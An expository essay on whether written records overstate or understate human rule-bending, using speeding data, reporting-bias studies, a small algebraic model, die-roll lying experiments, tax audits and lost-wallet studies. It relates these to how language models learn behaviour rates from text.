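# Whether written text overstates or understates how much humans actually bend rules

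## What counts as bending a rule, and how text becomes a model's evidence

People bend rules, and they also write about it in diaries, news reports, novels, court files and advice columns. Social scientists have long asked how closely the writing matches the behaviour, because they need to know how far to trust a survey or a newspaper. The question now matters for large language models too. These computer programs learn from very large collections of text, so their information about human behaviour comes mostly from what people have written down. If writing makes people look more or less honest than they are, a model trained on it may learn the same error.

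Speeding is a convenient example because machines measure it. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) draw on 78 automatic counters, which logged 598 million vehicles in 2024. Of the cars counted, 43% exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 44% did on motorways. The counters sit where no junctions, sharp bends or speed cameras slow drivers down, so the rate across the whole road network should be lower. American drivers seem to comply no more often. A field survey by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, found 68% of traffic over the limit on limited-access highways and between 56% and 58% on smaller roads.

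Very few of those trips can have left any written trace, but crashes do, especially bad ones. *Crashing the gates* (De Ceunynck, De Smedt and colleagues, 2015) matched seven years of Flemish television news to the official crash database. The two main channels had covered 0.6% of 183,822 crashes with injuries, but 22.5% of the 2,714 in which someone died on the spot. *News Coverage of Older Drivers’ Fatal Car Crashes* (Ichikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) found that Japan's two best-selling newspapers reported 45% and 22% of 12,987 fatal crashes, and that coverage rose with the number of dead.

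Someone who knew driving only from the news would therefore know a fair amount about fatal collisions but almost nothing about drivers doing 35 in a 30 zone. Even from the crash coverage, they might not learn much about broken rules. Japanese police recorded drunk driving in nearly 900 of those fatal crashes. Among drivers under 70, the papers reported only 6% to 16% of such crashes as drunk-driving cases, depending on the paper and the driver's age.

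### Petty and grave, common and rare, caught and uncaught

Rule-bending means breaking, stretching or evading a rule that others expect one to follow. It ranges from petty acts, such as speeding or padding an expense claim, to grave ones, such as fraud and violence. Because the term is so broad, no single answer to whether text overstates or understates rule-bending is likely to hold for all of it.

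Stretching is the awkward part of the definition. Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, surveyed 16,598 US drivers, and 49% agreed that going a little over the limit isn't really "speeding". Shown a residential street with a 25 mph limit, respondents said, on average, that speeding starts at 33 mph. Roadside counters use the posted limit, but people describing their own driving probably use their own sense of the word, which would give a different rate for the same street.

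Serious violations tend to be rare, but how serious a violation is and how often it happens are separate questions. In Britain, only 4% of cars on 30 mph roads and 7% on motorways exceeded the limit by more than 10 mph. In the American field survey, 16% to 19% of traffic was at least 10 mph over the limit, which is hard to call rare and, on a local road, not obviously minor.

Whether a driver is caught speeding affects whether the offence enters the written record. In 2025, 939,519 British drivers received penalty points for speeding off the motorway and another 216,141 for speeding on it, according to figures obtained by the road safety charity IAM RoadSmart. Many drivers who are caught take a speed awareness course instead of receiving points, and 1.84 million did so in 2024, according to the Department for Transport. That makes roughly three million a year in a country with tens of millions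 of drivers, whereas 61% of people in the charity's own survey admitted breaking a 30 mph limit within the past twelve months. Being caught by the police produces a ticket, sometimes a court record and occasionally a news item. Other speeding is recorded only if the driver or a witness chooses to write about it.

### Measuring the gap between conduct and text

The conduct rate is the share of occasions on which someone actually bends a given rule, or the share of people who do. These two figures can be very different, because many people may break a rule even if few break it on a given day. Britain's 43% is the share of passing cars that were speeding, so it doesn't measure how many drivers ever speed. In the American survey, 79% of drivers admitted to going well over the limit at least rarely (10 mph over in town, 15 mph over on highways), but the largest group, 34% of all drivers, did so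 only rarely.

The text share is the share of written accounts of such occasions that describe someone bending the rule. Text overstates rule-bending when the text share is higher than the conduct rate, and understates it when the text share is lower.

In an invented example, drivers break the speed limit on 430 of 1,000 trips. Ten of the drivers later write about their trip, and eight of them mention speeding. Speeding therefore appears in 80% of the written accounts but happened on only 43% of the trips, so the accounts overstate it even though 422 of the 430 speeding trips went unmentioned. Text can overstate rule-bending when most of it goes unreported, because people may write even less often about the rules they keep. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on how much more likely people are to write about one kind of trip than the other.

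Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* with counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by 15 to one, and lateness is a minor form of rule-bending. Sentences like "it was late" presumably inflate that ratio. But a program that extracted general claims about people from a different set of texts found lateness 31,168 times and punctuality 14 times, though such programs add their own distortions.

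Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits in how people communicate. People leave out what their audience already assumes, a principle that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, and pass on what the audience will find interesting. They therefore mention a pencil's color when it is blue but not when it is yellow.

These habits can make text overstate or understate how much people bend rules. A breach is worth reporting when everybody expects people to keep the rule, but not when nearly everybody breaks it, as with driving 5 mph over the limit on an empty road. Some ordinary conduct still appears indirectly, as something the writer takes for granted. For example, "for once I kept to the limit" implies that the writer usually speeds.

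Selection and concealment both contribute to the gap between how much people bend rules and how much text shows them doing so. Selection means that people are not equally likely to write about bending a rule and keeping one. Concealment means that people write about an occasion but hide or deny that anyone bent a rule, as when a driver writes to the insurer about the wet road and leaves out the speeding.

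Social desirability bias, people's tendency to describe themselves as better behaved than they are, is a common source of concealment. Researchers know it best from surveys, where people underreport their drug use and claim to have voted when they did not. Some people believe their own favourable answers, so the bias does not require lying. Steinbach and colleagues list deliberate misreporting among the possible weaknesses of their survey. The 21% of drivers who said they never go well over the limit is, if anything, probably too high.

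### What exactly text might overstate

Even with these terms defined, the claim that text overstates rule-bending can be about how many people bend rules, how often, how badly, or why. The answers to these four questions may differ, even for the same rule and the same set of articles.

Motive is the easiest of these to overlook. Only 4% of the American drivers said that they often or always speed because it is fun to bend the rules. Getting around slow drivers (31%), arriving sooner (25%) and not holding up traffic (21%) were far more common reasons. These are self-reports too, and "I didn't want to hold anyone up" is more comfortable to say than "I enjoyed it". Still, a novelist who made every speeding driver a thrill-seeker could get the number of speeders right but the motives of most of them wrong.

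Speeding is involved in a larger share of severe crashes than of minor ones. NHTSA's *Speeding* web page reports 11,288 deaths in speeding-related US crashes in 2024. The agency's fact sheet, *Speeding* (2026), classes 28% of that year's fatal crashes as speeding-related, compared with 13% of injury crashes and 8% of crashes that damaged only property. A reporter who covers only fatal crashes will therefore encounter speeding more than three times as often as one who covers only property-damage crashes.

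The 28% is well below the share of traffic over the limit in the American field survey (56% to 68%) and well above the share at least 10 mph over (16% to 19%). A reader who took fatal crashes as typical of the road would therefore underestimate ordinary speeding and overestimate serious speeding. The comparison is rough because the agency's category depends on charges and police judgement, and also includes racing and driving too fast for the conditions. Even so, it shows that we may be unable to say whether text overstates or understates speeding until we specify how far over the limit a driver must be to count.

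### How a language model learns from text

Training a language model begins with pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text (web pages, books, forum threads, news, computer code), cut it into short pieces, and have the program predict each piece from the ones before it. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the piece that actually came next. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text. If the text opens like a police report, the continuation will probably include an offence, and if it opens like a job application, the continuation will describe an applicant with few faults.

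Pretraining does not check this text against the world. If eight in ten accounts of car journeys in the training text mention speeding, a base model does its task well when eight in ten of the accounts it produces mention speeding too. That rate matches what people write but may be far from how often they actually speed. A model could in principle learn the real rate as well, since traffic statistics are also text, but the training task does not require it to use them when it continues a story.

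Post-training is the later stage of training that turns a base model into an assistant that behaves as its developers want. Developers train the model on examples of good replies, adjust it towards answers that human or automated raters prefer, and reward it for completing tasks such as fixing software. Post-training usually involves much less text than pretraining and builds on what the base model has learned. On one account, the persona selection model, post-training mainly selects one character from the many that pretraining made available.

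A model trained on text gets its evidence about human conduct mostly from accounts of it, rather than from the conduct itself. A person's drive to work is in the training data only if someone described or logged it. Many current models also train on pictures and video, but someone chose to record and post those too.

One exception is rule-bending that consists of text, such as a plagiarised essay, a fraudulent email, a fake review or an abusive comment. The training data then contain the act itself, usually without a label identifying it as rule-bending. Another is post-training, which can involve real actions with real feedback, though the actions are the model's own.

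### Two opposed expectations

It is reasonable to expect text to make people look better than they are. People write a great deal about themselves or their employers, under their own names and with something to lose, in CVs, company reports, funding applications and holiday letters. Obituaries and references are kind by convention. Prescriptive text, such as manuals and codes of conduct, sets out how people should act and describes following the rules as though that were what normally happens. The small evasions that fill an ordinary working week are too dull to write down. If this is right, a model that learned from text would underestimate how often people bend rules, and a model that imitated text might behave better than the people who wrote it.

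The opposite expectation, that text makes people look worse than they are, is equally reasonable. People rarely write about someone keeping a rule. News reports, crime novels, court judgments, complaints and online confessions are mostly written because someone did something wrong or was accused of it, and in the Flemish and Japanese figures, attention rises steeply with harm. A model trained on such text would treat misconduct as more normal than it is. If it imitated the people described there, it might cheat where a typical person would not.

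Someone who expects text to understate rule-bending can concede that murder gets far more than its share of attention, but reply that most rule-bending is petty and crime reporting rarely covers it. Someone who expects text to overstate it can reply that a manual doesn't describe any actual occasion, so it doesn't enter the text share at all, and that a prohibition is often evidence that somebody had been doing what it forbids. Much of the disagreement is about how many pages of self-description exist for every page of crime news, how heavily to weigh a padded expense claim against a killing, and whether a model that has read both the job application and the court report discounts the application as a sensible reader would.

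## How selection and concealment distort a written record

How often people write about something can differ greatly from how often it happens, so counting sentences is not a reliable way to estimate how often people do something. Many early programs for extracting general knowledge from text relied on something close to the assumption that the two frequencies match. Gordon and Van Durme collected their counts to show how badly that assumption can fail, and most of their examples have nothing to do with rules.

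### Word counts and real frequencies

Almost everyone has one head and one gallbladder. Yet in one collection of web text, phrases like "my head" and "her head" appeared 18.9 million times, while the same phrases with "gallbladder" appeared 17,419 times. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everybody born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that period in its database were famous.

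Crashes make a better test because official counts exist. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. There were roughly 7,300 mentions per plane crash, fewer than three per motorcycle crash and 0.4 per car crash. People also write about crashes from other years, other countries and films, so these aren't true rates of coverage. But only an enormous error of that kind could close the gap of about 2,700 to one between planes and motorcycles.

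Writers sometimes mention good outcomes more often than bad ones. "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Neutral phrases such as "entered the race" added only 22,512. Losing is less interesting to hear about than winning and less pleasant to admit, and the counts can't separate these reasons. Both could also apply to petty rule-bending, since someone who padded an expense claim would rather not mention it and few people would want to hear about it.

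Gordon and Van Durme add that people seldom mention trivial facts, even unusual ones, such as a scratch on somebody's arm. They also expect the bias to vary by genre, since a sports page and a celebrity magazine over-report different things. A single correction factor is therefore unlikely to convert how often text mentions something into how often it happens.

Selection of this kind also happens in everyday speech, without an editor or a paying audience. Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky (2020), in *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, studied recordings of 64 children at home with their parents. They took 1,901 adjective-noun pairs from the parents' speech and asked online raters questions such as "How common is it for a cow to be a brown cow?" The average rating was about 0.8 points below "about half the time" on a seven-point scale. Parents mentioned typical features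 somewhat more often to the youngest children, but even those children heard mostly about atypical ones. A larger follow-up, *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world*, found the same tendency in adults' conversations and in children's own speech.

These studies are about cows and carrots, so they are not direct evidence about conduct, but they suggest that private diaries and letters would be selective even if nobody wrote them to attract attention. Bergey and colleagues also point out that a child who hears about a purple carrot has usually seen plenty of orange ones. Children have no such check on things they know only from language, and most adults are in a similar position with burglary or their colleagues' tax returns.

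### What language models did with the bias

A language model might correct for the bias by combining clues from many texts, or it might make the bias worse. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which were prominent models at the time. They used published US statistics to estimate how often 20 things happen in a person's life, from blinking to being murdered. They compared those frequencies with word counts and with the scores the models gave to possible endings of sentences such as "The person is ...".

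All three models were further from the real frequencies than the word counts. On a standard measure of distance, where zero is a perfect match, the word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77. Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models overestimated very rare events and so amplified the bias in their training text.

Shwartz and Choi's figures for individual events are less uniform. Being murdered made up 3.0% of the total in the word counts, 7.9% in RoBERTa's scores and 5.2% in BERT's, but only 0.1% in GPT-2's. Being arrested made up 5.1% in the word counts and 9.9% in RoBERTa's scores, but about 0.5% or less in BERT's and GPT-2's. All of these figures are far above the real shares, which are far less than one in a billion. RoBERTa was the only model to exaggerate arrests more than the text did. Shwartz and Choi link its tendency to favor newsworthy events to its training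 on web pages.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, because those models were tiny by current standards. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models on the usual colour of objects such as carrots. For objects with a single typical colour, choosing the colour that most often precedes the noun in books gave the right answer 44% of the time, and RoBERTa did no better. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were right more than 80% of the time when the prompt included five worked examples.

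Rates of human behaviour seem to be harder for language models to estimate. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, compared models with ten US datasets, including surveys of drug use and arrest statistics. A score of 0 meant no better than guessing, and 100 meant statistically indistinguishable from the data. On the simpler tasks, the best average was 22 when models answered questions like "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and 41 when they had to state the probability. Newer models may well do better, but the gap suggests that a model can contain more information about a rate than its ordinary answers reflect.

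### A small model of a written record

Selection and concealment can push in opposite directions, and it is hard to judge by intuition which one wins. A little algebra helps. The model here is only an illustration and comes from none of these studies. It needs five quantities, all for one kind of rule:

- *p* is the conduct rate, counted by occasions rather than by people.
- *a* is the chance that someone writes about an occasion when a person bent the rule.
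- *b* is the chance that someone writes about an occasion when a person kept it.
- *m* is the share of written-up violations that the writer tells as compliance.
- *f* is the share of written-up compliance that the writer tells as a violation, through error, malice or boasting.

An account that simply leaves the violation out counts towards *m*, because it gives the reader no sign that anyone bent a rule.

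Out of all occasions, a fraction *pa* are violations that somebody writes about, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*b* are cases of compliance that somebody writes about. The share of written accounts that really concern a violation, *w*, is therefore:

*w* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Of those accounts, a share 1 − *m* describe the violation openly. Of the remaining accounts, a share *f* describe a violation that didn't happen. Adding the two gives:

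text share = *w*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *w*)*f*

In the earlier example of 1,000 invented car trips, 8 of the 430 speeding trips were written down, compared with 2 of the other 570. Assuming nobody lied or left anything out, speeding trips were about 5.3 times as likely to be written down, so they made up 43% of all trips but 80% of the written record.

Selection enters the formula only through the ratio *a*/*b*. If people wrote ten times as much about everything, *a* and *b* would both rise tenfold and the text share would stay the same, so more text of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found something similar in image captions, whose writers rarely say where things are or how many there are. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in one collection of web images really describe a spatial relation. Models trained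 on more captions did not pick up the missing skills by default. Changing the instructions to caption writers worked better, producing two to three times as many mentions of position and number.

Researchers can sometimes estimate what share of events gets reported. *Images of protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in two newspapers and on three television networks, and found that the media covered only a small fraction of the protests. *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print* (Myers and Caniglia, 2004) found that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* together covered fewer than half of the civil disorders of 1968 and 1969. The true share is presumably lower, because the study's full list of disorders came from newspapers across the country and misses any that no paper reported. Coverage depended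 partly on how intense a disorder was and how far away it happened.

Neither study gives *b*, because nobody lists the evenings when a city stayed calm. More generally, police and regulators record violations, but hardly anyone records compliance, so *a*/*b* is usually a guess.

### A ceiling that newsworthiness cannot lift

The text share is an average of 1 − *m* and *f*, weighted by *w*, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, whatever *a* and *b* are.

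If people wrote about every violation and never about compliance, but disguised half of the violations, readers would see violations in only half of the accounts, even though every account concerned one. Making violations more newsworthy would add disguised accounts as well as open ones.

Text must therefore understate a violation that is very common and often disguised, however interesting people find it. For example, the rate of speeding on British 30 mph roads is 43%. If drivers left the speeding out of more than 57% of their accounts of speeding trips, and nobody invented any, text would understate speeding no matter how much it interested people.

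Three cases show how much the result depends on the conduct rate. In all three, *f* is zero and writers disguise half of the violations they write about.

If a grave violation happens on one occasion in 1,000 and is 100 times as likely as compliance to be written about, about 9% of written accounts concern a violation. If half of those accounts hide the violation, about 4.5% of all accounts report one. The written record still overstates the violation's frequency by a factor of about 45.

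If the hundredfold advantage stays the same and people bend the rule on 60% of occasions, more than 99% of the accounts concern a violation, but the text share is only about 50%. Text then understates how often people bend the rule, and no amount of extra attention could raise the text share to 60%.

Selection and concealment can cancel out. If people bend a rule on 30% of occasions, and violations are 3.5 times as likely to be written about as compliance, then 60% of accounts concern a violation. If half of those accounts admit it, 30% of all accounts report a violation, which matches how often people bend the rule. With the same rate of admission, text overstates rule-bending when the ratio is above 3.5 and understates it when the ratio is below.

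When *f* is zero and *p* is below 1 − *m*, this break-even ratio is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m* − *p*). As *p* increases, the ratio rises slowly at first, then very steeply as *p* nears 1 − *m*.

| Conduct rate | Break-even *a*/*b* when writers disguise half of violations |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.25 |
| 30% | 3.5 |
| 40% | 6 |
| 45% | 11 |
| 49% | 51 |
| 50% or more | none |

At a 50% disguise rate, text overstates rare violations if they are just over twice as likely as compliance to reach print, and most grave offences must far exceed that ratio. For violations that happen nearly half the time, the ratio would have to be much higher. People who expect text to understate rule-bending and people who expect the opposite could both be right, about different rules. The 50% rate is only an assumption, and the true rate probably varies a lot between a driver's own letter and a police report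 on the same trip.

False accusations distort the record most when the act is rare, and they can make text overstate how often it happens even without selection. Suppose again that people bend the rule once in 1,000 occasions, but that writers are equally likely to report violations and compliance, and wrongly describe 1% of compliance as a violation. Violations then make up about 1.1% of written reports, 11 times the actual rate, and about 91% of those reported violations are false.

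### What the model leaves out

The statement "Everyone pads their expenses" describes no particular occasion, so it doesn't count toward the text share. It is still evidence about conduct, and a reader who believed it might ignore a hundred expense reports that show no padding. Remarks that only imply what is normal, such as Gordon and Van Durme's example "I hadn't slept in days", are also evidence.

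Early language models made poor use of such clues. Shwartz and Choi had five models choose the likelier of two outcomes. When the models also scored sentences in which an expected outcome failed to happen, accuracy fell for four of the five, apparently because the word "not" had little effect on the models' scores. Larger models may do better. Liu and colleagues asked what colour "most" objects of a kind are, and they suggest that the models may have learned what "most" means and that writers seldom use the word with unusual colours. If so, general remarks could help a model estimate how often people bend a rule, even when individual stories distort that rate. But "everyone does it" is a standard excuse, and people who bend a rule have a reason to exaggerate how many others do.

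The model also treats each occasion as either written about or not, but a single murder can produce thousands of articles. Letting *a* and *b* stand for the average number of accounts per occasion, which can be greater than one, easily fixes this. The ceiling still holds as long as *m* and *f* are shares of accounts, but retelling can change *m*. A company that hides a fraud may publish a few false reports, and after prosecutors expose the fraud, journalists may write hundreds of accurate ones. Exposure therefore raises the ceiling for the violations that come to light, which are probably the graver ones. Exact copies are a separate problem. Repeated references to the film *True Lies* led Gordon and Van Durme's program to produce the claim that lies may be true, and they suggest counting only distinct mentions.

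Fiction doesn't record real conduct, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it. In the case where people bend the rule 60% of the time, if 30% of all accounts are fiction and 90% of those show a violation, the combined share of accounts showing a violation rises from about 50% to about 62%. The record then slightly overstates rule-bending instead of understating it. Readers who can tell which stories are fiction can leave them out of the count. Those stories may still be useful for the behavior they present as normal, such as a detective parking illegally in every chapter with no comment from anyone.

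## How often people bend rules when conduct itself is measured

Researchers can sometimes measure how often people bend rules without relying on written accounts. Economists and psychologists tempt volunteers with small sums of money, tax authorities audit randomly chosen returns, and field researchers watch what people do in public. Their results range from under 5% to over 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they count, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

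### How a private die roll reveals cheating

People who cheat have a reason to hide it from researchers. In 2013, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi published a task that measures lying without requiring anyone to admit to it. In a typical version, a participant rolls a die in private, tells the researcher the number and receives that many dollars. The researcher can't tell whether a particular person who reports a 5 is lying. But a large, honest group would report each number about equally often, so the researcher can estimate how much the group as a whole lied.

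Suppose 600 people each roll a die once. About 100 of them should roll a 1, but only 48 report one. Nobody gains by falsely claiming a 1, so the other 52 presumably rolled a 1 and reported something higher. That means about 52% of the people who rolled a 1 lied. The share among all players is probably lower, because people who roll a 1 have the most to gain from lying.

The average claim shows how much people lied. Honest players would claim $3.50 on average, and players who all lied as much as possible would claim $6 each. If the average claim is actually $4.24, the group gained 74 cents per person by lying, about 30% of the $2.50 per person it could have gained.

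A coin works in much the same way. If heads pays and tails doesn't, and 655 of 1,000 people report heads, then about 155 of the roughly 500 who tossed tails, or 31%, must have lied. Researchers usually publish this figure, since people who tossed heads had no reason to lie. But only 15.5% of all 1,000 reports are false, and this is the figure to compare with a text share that covers every toss.

### Results from 44,050 choices

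*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 44,050 choices from experiments of this kind. The paper reports 565 experiments in its abstract and 558 in its analysis. All were anonymous, used real rewards and carried no punishment for lying.

Besides dice and coins, the collection covers two tasks. In a sender–receiver game, one player knows which option pays each player more and sends the other a true or false message about it. In a matrix task, people search grids of 12 numbers for the pair that adds up to 10, then report how many grids they solved and pay themselves for that number.

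| Task | Share of people who lied | Share of the possible gain they took |
|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | 51% | all or nothing |
| Die roll | 52% | 30% |
| Matrix task | 48% | 17% |
| Coin flip | 30% | all or nothing |

About as many people lied in the matrix task as in the die-roll task, but they lied by much less. One likely reason is that big lies were less plausible in the matrix task. A die is as likely to land on 6 as on 1, but in 91% of the matrix experiments no participant actually solved every grid, so a perfect score would have been hard to believe. Many matrix experiments also secretly tracked individuals, and participants lied less in these experiments, perhaps because they suspected the tracking. Some false matrix scores may be miscounts.

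In laboratories 49% of people lied, compared with 41% online or by telephone and 26% in field experiments. Field experiments used coin flips more often, and fewer people lied about coin flips, but after adjusting for such differences Gerlach and colleagues still found a gap of 15 percentage points between field and laboratory. The figure of one half may therefore not apply to everyday life.

Most participants were also young, and 77% of the experiments used students. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, a summary of the same research, the probability of lying fell from about 47% at age 20 to 35% at age 60. That suggests the population as a whole lies less often than these participants did. But non-students lied about as often as students once the analysis adjusted for other differences, so it is hard to say how much less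 often.

Publication bias, the tendency of striking results to be published more easily than dull ones, could distort all of these averages. One sign of it is that small, imprecise experiments report more extreme results than large ones. Gerlach and colleagues found evidence of bias in almost all their measures, so the research literature on cheating is itself a selective written record, but the direction of the bias varied. Statistical corrections lowered the estimated share of liars in coin flips and the estimated amount of lying in matrix and die-roll tasks, while one correction raised the figure for sender–receiver games.

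### How much people could have taken

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 429 die-roll and coin-flip experiments, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, to measure how much of the available money people took. On its scale, 0 means that a group's reports match what honest reporting would produce by chance, and 1 means that everyone claims the maximum. The average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Many of the same experiments must appear in both collections, so the two results are not independent.

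Reports stayed about equally honest whether the most a participant could gain was a few cents or $50. Honesty varied by country, but even in the countries with the most lying, people on average gave up about half of the possible gain.

Partial lies help explain the low average. In almost all the experiments with six-sided dice, people reported the second-best number more often than expected by chance. They may have thought a 5 would look less suspicious than a 6, or been unwilling to stray too far from the number they really rolled. Abeler and colleagues also looked at experiments in which people reported the results of many coin flips. Fewer than one participant in 20 claimed to have won every flip, which would almost certainly be false.

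That figure may be too low for other situations. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) reviews studies in which 2.5% to about 20% of people lied as much as possible, and 40% to nearly 70% were completely honest. In one study it cites, up to 91% of those who lied did so as much as possible, depending on how they had to report.

Protte and Mir Djawadi also ran a die-roll experiment in which participants might be checked and fined for lying. When a machine did the checking and participants didn't know exactly how, fewer of them told partial lies, and more were either fully honest or claimed the maximum. The usual preference for small lies therefore seems to depend partly on which lies people think will go unpunished.

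### Disputed averages and fraudulent data

Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) argue in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on their research-methods blog Data Colada, that we can't conclude from the table that dice bring out more dishonesty than coins, because the experiments differ in too many other ways.

Their clearest example is a study that offered people a Lindt chocolate for reporting the right side of a coin. The researchers ran it in 16 countries under three conditions, so it counts as 48 of the 163 coin-flip experiments. Only 18% of people lied, and some of the others may not have wanted the chocolate. Counting the study once instead of 48 times would raise the coin-flip average from 30% to 35%. The die-roll average also includes unusual experiments, such as one with 12 Franciscan nuns, none of whom appears to have lied for gain.

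The experiments in which everyone supposedly lied are also doubtful. In one, 60 students tossed a coin four times and earned a euro for each tails. About four of them should have got no tails, but nobody reported that result, so the meta-analysis recorded 100% dishonesty for all 60 based on the reports of about four. In another experiment, participants could choose between a game that allowed cheating and one that paid twice as much but prevented it. Unsurprisingly, everyone who chose the first game cheated, and the 100% figure excluded everyone who chose the other.

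Gerlach and colleagues accepted several of these points, corrected their data and left out experiments with too few people at the lowest outcome. The share of liars was then 30% for coins and 50% for dice, almost the same as before. They also agreed that the averages reflect which experiments researchers happened to run. The criticism does little to weaken the finding that many people cheat when they safely can, but it means that 30% and 50% can't be treated as constants of human behaviour.

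Fraud is a more serious problem. In 2021 the journal *PNAS* retracted a well-known paper that said people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top, after the blog Data Colada presented evidence that someone had fabricated the data from its field experiment with a car insurer. *Psychological Science* retracted two more papers in 2023 amid further fraud allegations from the blog.

The weakness extends beyond papers with suspect data. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) examined 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles in the meta-analysis. He estimated that only about 38% of the significant results would be significant again in exact replications. In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one test, the results were too uniform to be plausible. Bartoš stresses, however, that many individual studies are probably sound.

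Most of those tests concern what makes people cheat more or less, such as a moral reminder or a change of mood. Researchers estimate the basic rate of cheating more simply, by comparing what people report with known odds. Many separate research groups have done this, so a few fabricated papers could not shift the estimate much. Figures from the matrix task deserve more caution because selective publication seems to have inflated them. A large replication in 2018 also failed to confirm the task's most famous result, that recalling the Ten Commandments makes people cheat less.

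### Random tax audits

Tax returns involve larger sums than dice experiments and a real risk of punishment. Tax authorities usually investigate returns that already look suspicious, so their findings don't represent returns in general. Auditing a random sample avoids this problem and gives an estimate for everyone who files.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a tax experiment in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half. People had declared almost all the income that an employer or bank had already reported to the authority, but left out a substantial share of the income that only they could report. Overall evasion was modest because employers and banks reported most income. Letters threatening an audit made people declare more of their self-reported income and had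 no effect on the rest.

American figures show a similar contrast. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* (2026), US taxpayers report wages with 99% accuracy but misreport about 55% of income that nobody else reports in any detail, such as some rent and business income. These percentages are shares of money, so they don't measure how many taxpayers cheat. Wage earners and business owners may also differ in character. Still, many people have both kinds of income, and Kleven and colleagues concluded that Danes complied mainly because they had little chance to cheat successfully.

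British tax figures look different depending on whether one counts returns or money. According to *Tax gaps* (2024), from the UK tax authority HMRC, 30% of the returns that people filed for themselves in 2020–21 declared too little tax, up from around 23% in the preceding years. The rate was 39% for people with businesses and 24% for others. Nearly half of the under-declared returns were short by less than £500. Small companies seem to under-declare more often. The accounting firm KPMG cites an HMRC finding that 55% of them declared too little corporation tax in 2022–23.

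The shortfall is much smaller when measured in money. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) attributes 35% of the missing tax to carelessness, 16% to honest error and only 12% to evasion. By that estimate, evasion costs less than 1% of all tax due, although HMRC puts some other deliberate conduct, such as working entirely off the books, in separate categories. A large share of those 30% of returns may therefore involve no deliberate rule-bending, but it's hard to tell how large, because auditors have to infer intent and evaders can claim they were careless.

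The same difficulty arises in the United States. *Tax Fraud* (2026), by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, estimates losses from tax fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. That is about 2% to 6% of tax owed, whereas Americans fail to pay roughly 15% voluntarily and on time. The head of the US tax authority objected that GAO's definition of fraud was too broad and included ordinary non-compliance, according to Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*.

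Random audits also miss businesses the tax authority doesn't know about, as Tax Policy Associates' *Cash is our preferred method of payment* (2026) points out. Official estimates for recent years are partly projections, and later data can change them a lot. HMRC put the 2022–23 tax gap at 4.8% in 2024, 5.7% in 2025 and 6.6% in 2026. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) rates the uncertainty of its estimate for small companies' corporation tax as "high".

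The British debate about these figures is an example of selection. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) argues that people have partly confused the small-business tax gap with worries about criminal barbers, sweet shops and vape shops. Stories about such shops are more interesting than an overclaimed expense, but the shops can account for only a small part of the problem if more than half of small companies understate their tax on their returns.

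### Lost wallets and passing cars

Lost-wallet experiments test honesty among people who don't know they are being studied. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, museums and other front desks in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each wallet was transparent and contained business cards with the owner's email address. The researchers counted how many employees contacted the owner.

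Employees were more likely to contact the wallet's owner when it held more money, even though they had more to gain by keeping it. About 40% did so when it held no money, compared with 51% when it held the equivalent of about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where some wallets held about $94, the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one.

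The researchers attribute this partly to concern for the owner and partly to people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves, which grows with the amount of money. Employees did not return 60% of the empty wallets, but many probably just forgot or didn't bother, so this figure is not a theft rate. Neglecting a stranger's grocery list is a much pettier lapse than keeping $94, and it was much more common.

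Cohn and colleagues asked members of the public and professional economists to predict the results. The public expected returns to fall as the money increased, and the economists expected little difference, but returns rose. This shows that a plausible belief about dishonesty, which many writers would presumably share, can be wrong about the direction of an effect. It doesn't prove that people are too cynical about each other in general.

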